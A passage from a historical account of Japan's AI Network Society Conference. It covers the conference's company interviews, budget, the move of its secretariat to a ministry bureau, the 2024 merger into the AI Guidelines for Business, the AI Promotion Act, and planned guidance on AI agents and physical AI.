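- Aizuwakamatsu tested a system that scored households for the likelihood of elder abuse, using data such as age, income and disability. Many households with high scores were known cases of abuse. That result does not tell us how many families the system would wrongly put under suspicion.

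One presenter, the national research institute NICT, warned that "explainable AI" might produce convincing justifications for bad judgments, and said that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that its explanations were valid.

The conference concluded from these hearings that many businesses were already acting on its principles and that some had gone further by building ethical checks into the design process or extending them to suppliers. It also compared how countries had used AI against COVID-19. Governments differed most over contact tracing and personal data, and the conference thought it might have to consider relaxing some principles in an emergency. In September 2021 the Institute for Information and Communications Policy presented the findings to the Cabinet Office's council in a slide deck, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書2021* (2021).

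The report of 25 July 2022 drew on 15 presentations in five sessions: eleven by companies, two by professors and two by data consortia. West Japan Railway was developing a system that uses station cameras to find passengers who might need help, such as wheelchair users. The AI uses only the outline of a person's skeleton and does not identify anyone. At Mercari, an online marketplace, AI picks out listings that may be counterfeit and employees make the final decision. The company said the cost of these checks needed more study. NTT Data described the risk of hidden backdoors in models bought from others. It saw no alternative to inspecting the source code and judging whether the supplier was trustworthy.

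The conference drew much the same conclusions from the 2022 interviews as it had the year before, with more on supply chains. It recommended that developers and users check where their data and models come from, and that people make the final decision on AI's judgments. It also noted that outside bodies were beginning to offer checklists and monitoring, which could help companies unable to build their own.

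### Who was missing from the interviews

The conference looked for "advanced or ambitious" initiatives, and the presenters described their own work. Such cases can show that a practice is feasible in at least one organisation and what people find difficult when applying a principle, but not how common a practice is or whether it prevents harm. A company whose ethics committee had failed, or which had never thought about the subject, was unlikely to be invited and had little reason to come. The conference cautioned in the 2021 report that the examples might not suit every business, because the type of AI, the industry and the size of the company matter.

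Six of the 18 companies that presented for the 2021 report belonged to groups that had a seat on the conference in October 2018: Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, IBM, NEC and NTT Data. This means the conference was partly collecting evidence from its own members, though that doesn't make their accounts false.

Consumer groups are the most obvious absence from the interviews. MIC's *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022), the press release for that year's report, describes interviews with developers, service providers, business users and consumer users, but no consumer group presented for either the 2021 or the 2022 report. The conference wrote in 2021 that it was particularly important to bring in the opinions of users and user groups, yet none of the 15 presenters it heard afterwards was a consumer group. Consumer representatives did sit on the panel, so consumers' views were not wholly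 absent, but the representatives were there to comment on companies' presentations, not to present evidence of their own.

The interviews provide some evidence that companies used the guidelines. While drafting its AI policy of December 2020, Fujifilm consulted both sets, along with principles from Europe, the United States, China, the OECD and other Japanese companies. KDDI, a telecommunications company, referred to both before publishing nine principles of its own in August 2021. Because Fujifilm consulted so many texts, we can't tell how much the conference influenced its policy. According to the 2022 report, only some Japanese businesses had published any AI principles.

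### Budget, forums and the law section

The project was small. Its budget for fiscal 2019 was 51 million yen, a little under half a million US dollars at the time, according to MIC's budget review sheet, *令和2年度行政事業レビューシート* (2020). The ministry spent 28 million yen of this, all on outside contractors, so that amount excludes the salaries of the institute's officials.

| Spending in fiscal 2019 | Contractor | Million yen |
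|---|---|---|
| Study of policies for an "inclusive AI economy" | InfoCom Research | 9.8 |
| Study of the prospects for AI use and of how to apply the Utilization Guidelines | Japan Research Institute | 8.3 |
| Support for the conference, two half-year contracts | OMC | 3.6 |
| Planning and running an international forum | MM Research Institute | 5.1 |
| Inviting the forum's speakers | OMC | 1.1 |

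The ministry cancelled the forum planned for March 2020 because of COVID-19. If it had gone ahead, spending would have reached about 48 million yen. The budget for fiscal 2020 was 41 million yen, with 30 million for two studies and 11 million for one event. In both years, more of the money was for research than for presenting and discussing the work. The second study in the table probably supplied material for the 2020 report, which covers the same two subjects, so consultants as well as officials may have contributed to the text.

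The sheet gives an unusually frank reason for the spending. The ministry wanted to keep international discussion from focusing only on AI's risks and to prevent rules that would put Japan at a disadvantage. The sheet also lists Ogawa (尾川豊) as head of the institute's research department. He is very probably the Ogawa who was a chief research officer there in May 2016, which would mean that at least one person in the drafting office knew the work from its first year.

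The ministry held the next forum online on 1 March 2021. The programme in MIC's *Global Forum on AI Network Society* (2021) opens with Robert Gordon, an economist known for his work on American growth, and includes Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's work on science and technology. The panels discussed the data economy, AI during the pandemic and governance. At the following forum, on 1 March 2022, Laura Veldkamp, an economist who studies the value of data, gave the keynote, and Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke on turning AI ethics into governance, according to MIC's *Global Forum on AI Network Society 2022* (2022). Several speakers at the two events came from companies that the conference had interviewed.

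At the 2022 forum, the conference heard opinions on the European Union's proposed AI Act, which would also apply to Japanese companies selling AI systems in Europe. One participant accepted that it was better to prevent problems than to fix them later, but feared that the law would slow innovation. Another thought companies might have to adapt to the strictest rules in the world. The conference summarised these views in its 2022 report without attributing them.

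The institute also added an AI section to its study group on information and communications law, giving such questions a more academic setting. The notice founding the section is undated, but it cites the 2019 report, which had called for work on the legal system for AI. Hirano chaired the section, and specialists from outside law could join. Members present research on legislation, court decisions and theory in Japan and abroad. The group does not try to reach conclusions, and its members do not speak for the ministry. It could therefore discuss binding law more freely than the conference, whose guidelines were explicitly soft law, though any effect on policy would be hard to trace.

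### The review of 2022

By 2022 the Draft R&D Guidelines were five years old and the Utilization Guidelines were three. The conference checked both against 67 foreign and international guidelines, 22 guidelines from Japanese businesses and organisations, the practices described in its interviews, and cases in which AI had caused problems.

The comparison with other guidelines produced a list of 22 values, 16 of which were already in a table the conference made in 2019. Of the six additions, the conference singled out four: robustness, responsibility, traceability, and monitoring and auditing. The existing text already mentioned robustness under safety and the keeping of logs under transparency. The difference over accountability was more substantial, because some foreign texts, such as the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health, extend it to responding when something goes wrong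 and providing relief.

The cases of harm came from 14 official documents and covered areas such as hiring, crime prediction and medical AI. The conference found that its principles generally covered the values at stake, and that the problem was putting them into effect. This test was easy to pass because principles as broad as fairness and safety will cover almost any accident after the fact. The conference also thought risks well beyond the guidelines' scope were unlikely for the time being. None of its categories concerned systems that generate text or images, and OpenAI released ChatGPT four months later.

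The review identified several assumptions that had aged:

- The line between developing AI and using it had blurred, which made two separate guidelines harder to justify.
- Developers were less specialised than the drafters had expected, and many consumers did not know when they were using AI.
- The name "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" no longer fitted a text that Japanese companies used at home. One member thought the document had played its historical role.

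The conference made no revisions at this stage but used its findings to pose questions, including whether to add the four values as principles, although it had earlier wanted as few principles as possible. It kept its commitments to technological neutrality, innovation and avoiding excessive burdens. It also raised the possibility of checklists and certification. It had deleted a proposal for voluntary certification in 2017 after critics objected, but by April 2022 a cloud industry association was certifying companies that disclosed safety information about their AI services.

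Officials were still preparing the drafts in 2022. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書2022 骨子（案）* (2022), an outline dated 27 April, gives only "secretariat" in place of an author's name. It puts the review before the interviews. The published report reverses that order and adds a chapter on future work, in which the conference committed to a further review that would consider whether to combine the two guidelines. MIC and METI eventually combined them in 2024.

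## The handover to a ministry bureau and the joint business guidelines, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 the conference promised to consider combining its two guidelines. When that work began in mid-2023, one of MIC's bureaus was acting as secretariat instead of the institute. Attendance lists show that this change happened well before the ministry's other documents reflected it. In April 2024 the ministry was still posting committee rules that gave the job to the institute, and the first chart to name the new office is from December 2024.

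### When the secretariat moved

On 22 June 2022, the institute's director and the head of its research department, Ogawa, attended a joint session of the conference and its AI Governance Committee, according to MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第22回）AIガバナンス検討会（第18回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2022). When MIC released the conference's report the next month, it still named the institute as convenor.

The conference's committee on the economics of AI met on 25 November 2022. Every ministry official named in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩ経済検討会（第19回）／データ専門分科会（第19回）合同会議 議事概要* (2022) had a post at the institute. Ogawa no longer headed the research department. The secretariat answered questions about a statistical model of companies' data use, such as why the result for the information and communications industry was negative. The institute was probably still serving the separate committee on governance too.

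By 28 June 2023, the named participants in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回）合同会議 議事概要* (2023) no longer included an institute official. Takamura (高村), a counsellor in the Information and Communications Bureau (情報流通行政局), answered the members' questions about the planned guidelines and said "we" would write them. In February, an official of the same name was already in charge of the secretariat for a committee of the ministry's formal advisory council.

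The handover therefore took place between 25 July 2022 and 28 June 2023, very probably after November 2022. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023) dates the institute's conference from October 2016 to 2022, which is consistent with this, although the author may have used the last annual report as the end point.

The institute kept a formal connection. Its director was one of 15 named officials at the October 2023 session and attended again in December 2023, December 2024 and March 2025. Under the 2018 charter, the conference still belonged to the director. The committee rules posted with the April 2024 membership list still assigned administration to the institute's research department, but they describe the committee's tasks as they stood in 2018, so officials seem to have replaced the list without revising the rules. According to MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第31回）AIガバナンス検討会（第27回）合同会議 議事要旨*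 (2025), members approved a charter and committee rules by email in the autumn of 2025. This presumably brought the documents up to date.

The minutes don't record a reason for the handover. The most likely reason is that the work had become urgent and political. In May 2023 the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency, launched a process to agree on rules for generative AI. The same month the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts at the Cabinet Office, published a provisional list of issues. MIC now had to negotiate abroad and write a joint text with METI by the end of the year. A bureau that makes policy is better suited to this work than an institute for medium- to long-term research. The change could also have been an ordinary reshuffle of duties.

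The secretariat later moved again. MIC's *令和６年度 AIネットワーク社会推進会議・AIガバナンス検討会 活動について* (2024), which contains the chart of 18 December 2024, places it in the counsellor's office of the Information and Communications Bureau. MIC's *今年度の活動について* (2025) places it in the AI Policy Promotion Office of the Global Strategy Bureau. An official from that bureau had been reporting to the conference on the G7 process since 2023, so the second move put the domestic guidelines and the international talks in the same bureau.

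### Three guidelines into one

The Guidelines for Business replaced MIC's 2017 and 2019 guidelines and METI's 2022 governance guidelines for putting AI principles into practice. At the June 2023 meeting, Takafumi Ochiai (落合孝文), a lawyer on the AI Governance Committee, said that METI's text described how companies could check themselves, while MIC's set out broadly what they should do about risks. Takamura thought the greatest benefit of a merger was that one document could cover both the duties and how to assess and carry them out.

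The members wanted more than the officials thought they could deliver in six months. Nobuhiro Endo (遠藤信博) of NEC asked for a common standard so that Japanese practice would be compatible with rules elsewhere. Takamura agreed that someone had to write one, but doubted that a general guideline could go into such technical detail. Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川裕志), a computer scientist, complained that the discussion focused too much on ChatGPT. He thought many conflicts would arise after companies adapted a general model to their own purposes. Hiroshi Yamakawa (山川宏) warned that someone might build artificial general intelligence outside Japan's jurisdiction.

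Takamura answered that he wanted to produce something publishable as a "rush job" (突貫工事). He expected people to call the first version inadequate and to want to keep discussing it. He also told the members that the government had not given up on binding law. The guidelines would be Japan's way of implementing whatever the G7 and the OECD agreed on, and could differ somewhat from American or European texts.

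MIC and METI acted as joint secretariat, according to their *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). MIC consulted its conference and governance committee, and METI consulted its own panel and working group. MIC's members received the first outline in June and then commented mainly by email. The Cabinet Office's council had an outline on the agenda of its 40-minute meeting on 8 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Sanae Takaichi, who had handed out the eight principles at Takamatsu, attended as minister for science and technology policy.

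MIC's members discussed a full draft on 20 December, and the public could comment from 20 January to 19 February 2024. On 14 March all the panels met together to review the comments and the revised text. METI's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第３回）合同会議 議事次第* (2024) lists the meeting documents as a main text, an appendix, a checklist, a hypothetical case involving several companies, and references to foreign guidelines. MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要* (2024) lists 53 members or stand-ins at the meeting, which lasted 90 minutes. A group that large could approve or object to a text in that time but not write one, so officials must have done most of the drafting, using whatever members sent them between meetings.

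The ministries reported version 1.0 of the guidelines to the AI Strategy Council on 19 April 2024 and published it. It covers people who develop, provide or use AI in business, but not private consumers. It treats developers, providers and users as separate roles, so a company can look up the risks and responses for its own role. Ochiai had asked for attention to those who supply data, but the guidelines did not give them a separate role.

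The December 2024 chart lists PwC, the professional services firm, as a contractor to both ministries, a role it still had in March 2026. The same paper lists the secretariat's other tasks for the year, including seminars, desk research on AI governance in Japan and abroad, and surveys of companies. Outside firms commonly do such work, and the institute had paid consultants for studies in 2019. But the paper does not specify which tasks officials did and which the contractor did, so it is unclear whether PwC wrote any of the guidelines.

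### Which principles survived

The table compares the headings in the three MIC texts with the ten common principles of 2024.

| Heading | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, safety, security, privacy, accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controllability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| User assistance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ethics | Yes | Yes | Now "human dignity and individual autonomy" and "fairness" | Now "human-centredness" and "fairness" |
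| Collaboration | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proper utilization, data quality | No | No | Yes | Both under safety |
| Education and literacy, fair competition, innovation | No | No | No | Yes |

Five of the eight headings from Takamatsu remained in the 2024 list, but the list's structure comes from the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of 2019. The Social Principles had seven headings, one of which combined fairness, accountability and transparency. Splitting that heading into three and adding safety gives the ten headings of 2024. Collaboration, the telecommunications ministry's own addition, is not among them.

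The wording on transparency changed more than the heading. In 2016 developers were to ensure that people could explain and verify a system's behaviour. From 2017 they only had to pay attention to this, and in 2019 users of AI were asked to do the same.

The 2024 guidelines apply to everyone in the AI supply chain. They return to the firm verb of 2016 for verification, asking companies to make sure that systems remain verifiable. They qualify the duty to inform, asking companies to give information to the people concerned within reasonable limits, as far as this is necessary and technically possible. The emphasis also moved from explaining a machine's judgment to passing information between people.

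A Cabinet Office study group gave the best argument for that shift in its draft interim report, *中間とりまとめ（案）* (2024). Suppose a developer assesses a model's risks and hands the model to a provider, who trains it further and sells a service based on it. The model's abilities have changed, so the original assessment may no longer hold, and the customer has no way of knowing. The study group wanted developers, providers and users to share the risk information they needed, but only what was truly necessary, because much of that information is a trade secret.

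### The AI Promotion Act and the Cabinet Office

The study group also argued for a law in its report. Guidelines can keep up with technology, but they depend on companies' goodwill. In an international survey that the group cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to use AI safely, and 77% thought AI needed regulation. The group recommended legal restrictions only for problems that voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve. It also wanted a legal basis for a central body to direct AI policy.

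Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, is in substance addressed to companies, and the Act has no penalties (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026, *日本のAI法制*). Article 13 provides for a government guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The AI Strategy Headquarters, set up under the Act, adopted this guideline on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet approved a basic plan for AI four days later.

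The ministries' guidelines now have a government-wide text above them. According to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026), the Article 13 guideline tells companies to draw on international norms, standards and "various guidelines", and the basic plan commits the government to maintaining and publicising such guidelines. The Guidelines for Business thus gained official backing but became one item in a Cabinet Office list of ministries' guidance, and they remain voluntary. The arrangement may not last, because the second basic plan (July 2026) calls for continual review of the whole system, including the Act.

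### New versions, and how many companies use them

The ministries call the guidelines a "living document". In *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* (2025), METI official Shiho Nagano (永野志保) put the pace of updates at about one or two a year, with no fixed schedule.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | Merger of the three earlier guidelines |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | Routine update |
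| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Fuller year-end revision |
| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | First definitions of AI agents and physical AI |
| Next | Late March 2027, planned | Measures for agents and physical AI, sorted by role |

In 2025 MIC also divided the work between the two panels. The AI Governance Committee now discusses the revisions, and its parent body, the AI Network Society Conference, approves them.

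For version 1.2, members wanted examples of specific risks and measures as AI agents spread. They also questioned whether the three roles still matched reality, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026). The new version defines an AI agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a goal. Physical AI takes in sensor data, makes decisions autonomously and acts on the world through motors or other moving parts. The revision added guidance on risks such as unintended actions, and on measures such as requiring human approval and giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

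In a survey of companies belonging to five industry associations in October and November 2025, 81% of respondents knew of the guidelines and 46% had used them in their work on AI governance, up from 79% and 40% the year before. The rise in use may not be real, because the earlier survey had only 80 responses, from members of three associations, and one of the two associations added in 2025 is devoted to AI governance. Both surveys provide little information about small companies outside such associations.

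Respondents and panel members made broadly similar complaints that the text was too long, hard to search and too abstract. One compared it to a reference manual and said it explains what to do, while companies want to know how to do it. Another suggested rewarding companies that comply, since compliance is voluntary. The secretariat proposed videos, a chatbot, a web version and an award for good practice. Fujitsu had already turned the ten principles into a set of *karuta*, a traditional Japanese card game, and tried it with pupils at a girls' school.

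### AI agents and the return of controllability

On 30 October 2026 the AI Governance Committee began work on the next version of the guidelines. The secretariat conceded that version 1.2 covered AI agents only in a basic way, with measures added to the existing text, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It proposed six groups of measures: managing permissions, controlling autonomous action, protecting what an agent learns and remembers, connecting to outside services and other agents, safety, and preventing people from trusting AI too much. Developers, providers and users would have separate tasks in each group.

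| Measure | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | Limit the data the model can consult | Give the agent as few rights as possible over tools and other software | Check regularly that it stays within its rights |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Build in a "circuit breaker" that detects trouble and halts the system | Monitor the whole service | Have a clear procedure for stopping it |
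| Human approval | Design the model on the assumption that a person will approve its actions | Offer functions such as approval requests in a chat | Decide how approval should work |

This is in effect the 2017 principle of controllability, though the proposal doesn't use that name. The proposal doesn't answer the old objection that nobody knows whether people can always shut an AI down, but it is much more concrete than the 2017 principle about who should do what. For robots and other physical AI, it adds emergency stop buttons, physical limits on movement and safety devices that work independently of the software.

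The long list of tasks for users includes reading logs, checking permissions, training staff and designing approval procedures. A large company's IT department could manage these, but a small firm or a town hall might not. The secretariat asked the members whether any of the tasks were too difficult, whether agents should have their own chapter, and how far the text should deal with several agents working together.

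To make the guidelines easier to read, the secretariat also wants to shorten the seven-page introduction and move the eleven company case studies to a separate volume, with more examples from small firms and from companies that use AI rather than sell it. A nine-member working group, chaired by Nakagawa, has been reviewing the section on risks since August. Its terms of reference assign the secretariat jointly to MIC's AI Policy Promotion Office, METI and the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2024. The conference is due to consider the new version in early March 2027.

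The guidelines are also shaping rules elsewhere. Japan's Digital Agency told the October meeting that it would consider adopting the revised text on agents in its own guidance for government offices. ASPIC, a cloud industry association, described a certification scheme it launched in 2026 for services with built-in generative AI. ASPIC said it designed the scheme to put government policy, chiefly the guidelines, into concrete form. An outside reviewer checks whether a provider discloses details such as which model it uses and whether it trains on customers' data.

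### What the institute does on AI now

In March 2026 the institute returned to long-range questions, opening a study group on the relationship between people and digital technology up to about 2050. As in 2016, the group is formally the director's, and the research department is its secretariat. Toshie Takahashi (高橋利枝), a professor at Waseda University, chairs the group, which had eleven members in April, mostly academics.

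At the seventh meeting, on 27 October 2026, the secretariat presented its first summary of the discussions, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIと脳情報技術で問われる「人間中心」* (2026). According to the summary, AI agents and brain-reading devices are becoming involved in how people think and form intentions, while robots and touch technology extend what people can do physically. As these two changes combine, it becomes harder to tell who made a decision and who is responsible for it. The secretariat concluded that the modern idea of a person as an autonomous decision-maker may come into question. It proposed that the group consider what "human-centred" should mean, and how to govern the information environment given its effects on people's thinking.

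The institute's 2016 conference had already raised concerns about brain data and human autonomy, but the new group has more specialised advice on them. Satoshi Nishida (西田知史), a brain researcher on secondment to MIC, told the group that by 2050 it might be possible to read information from the brain, but writing information to it would still be hard. Nishida expected unauthorised access to brain data to become a serious problem.

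Tomokiyo Kokubo (小久保智淳), a constitutional lawyer at Keio University, argued that consent gives too little protection because users can't foresee what such complex technology will do to them. Kokubo suggested discussing a right to refuse certain kinds of interference with one's thought processes and a right to disconnect from AI systems.

The group is identifying the issues this fiscal year and will examine them in more depth next fiscal year. It plans to hear from experts on democracy, social media, advertising and general-purpose AI.
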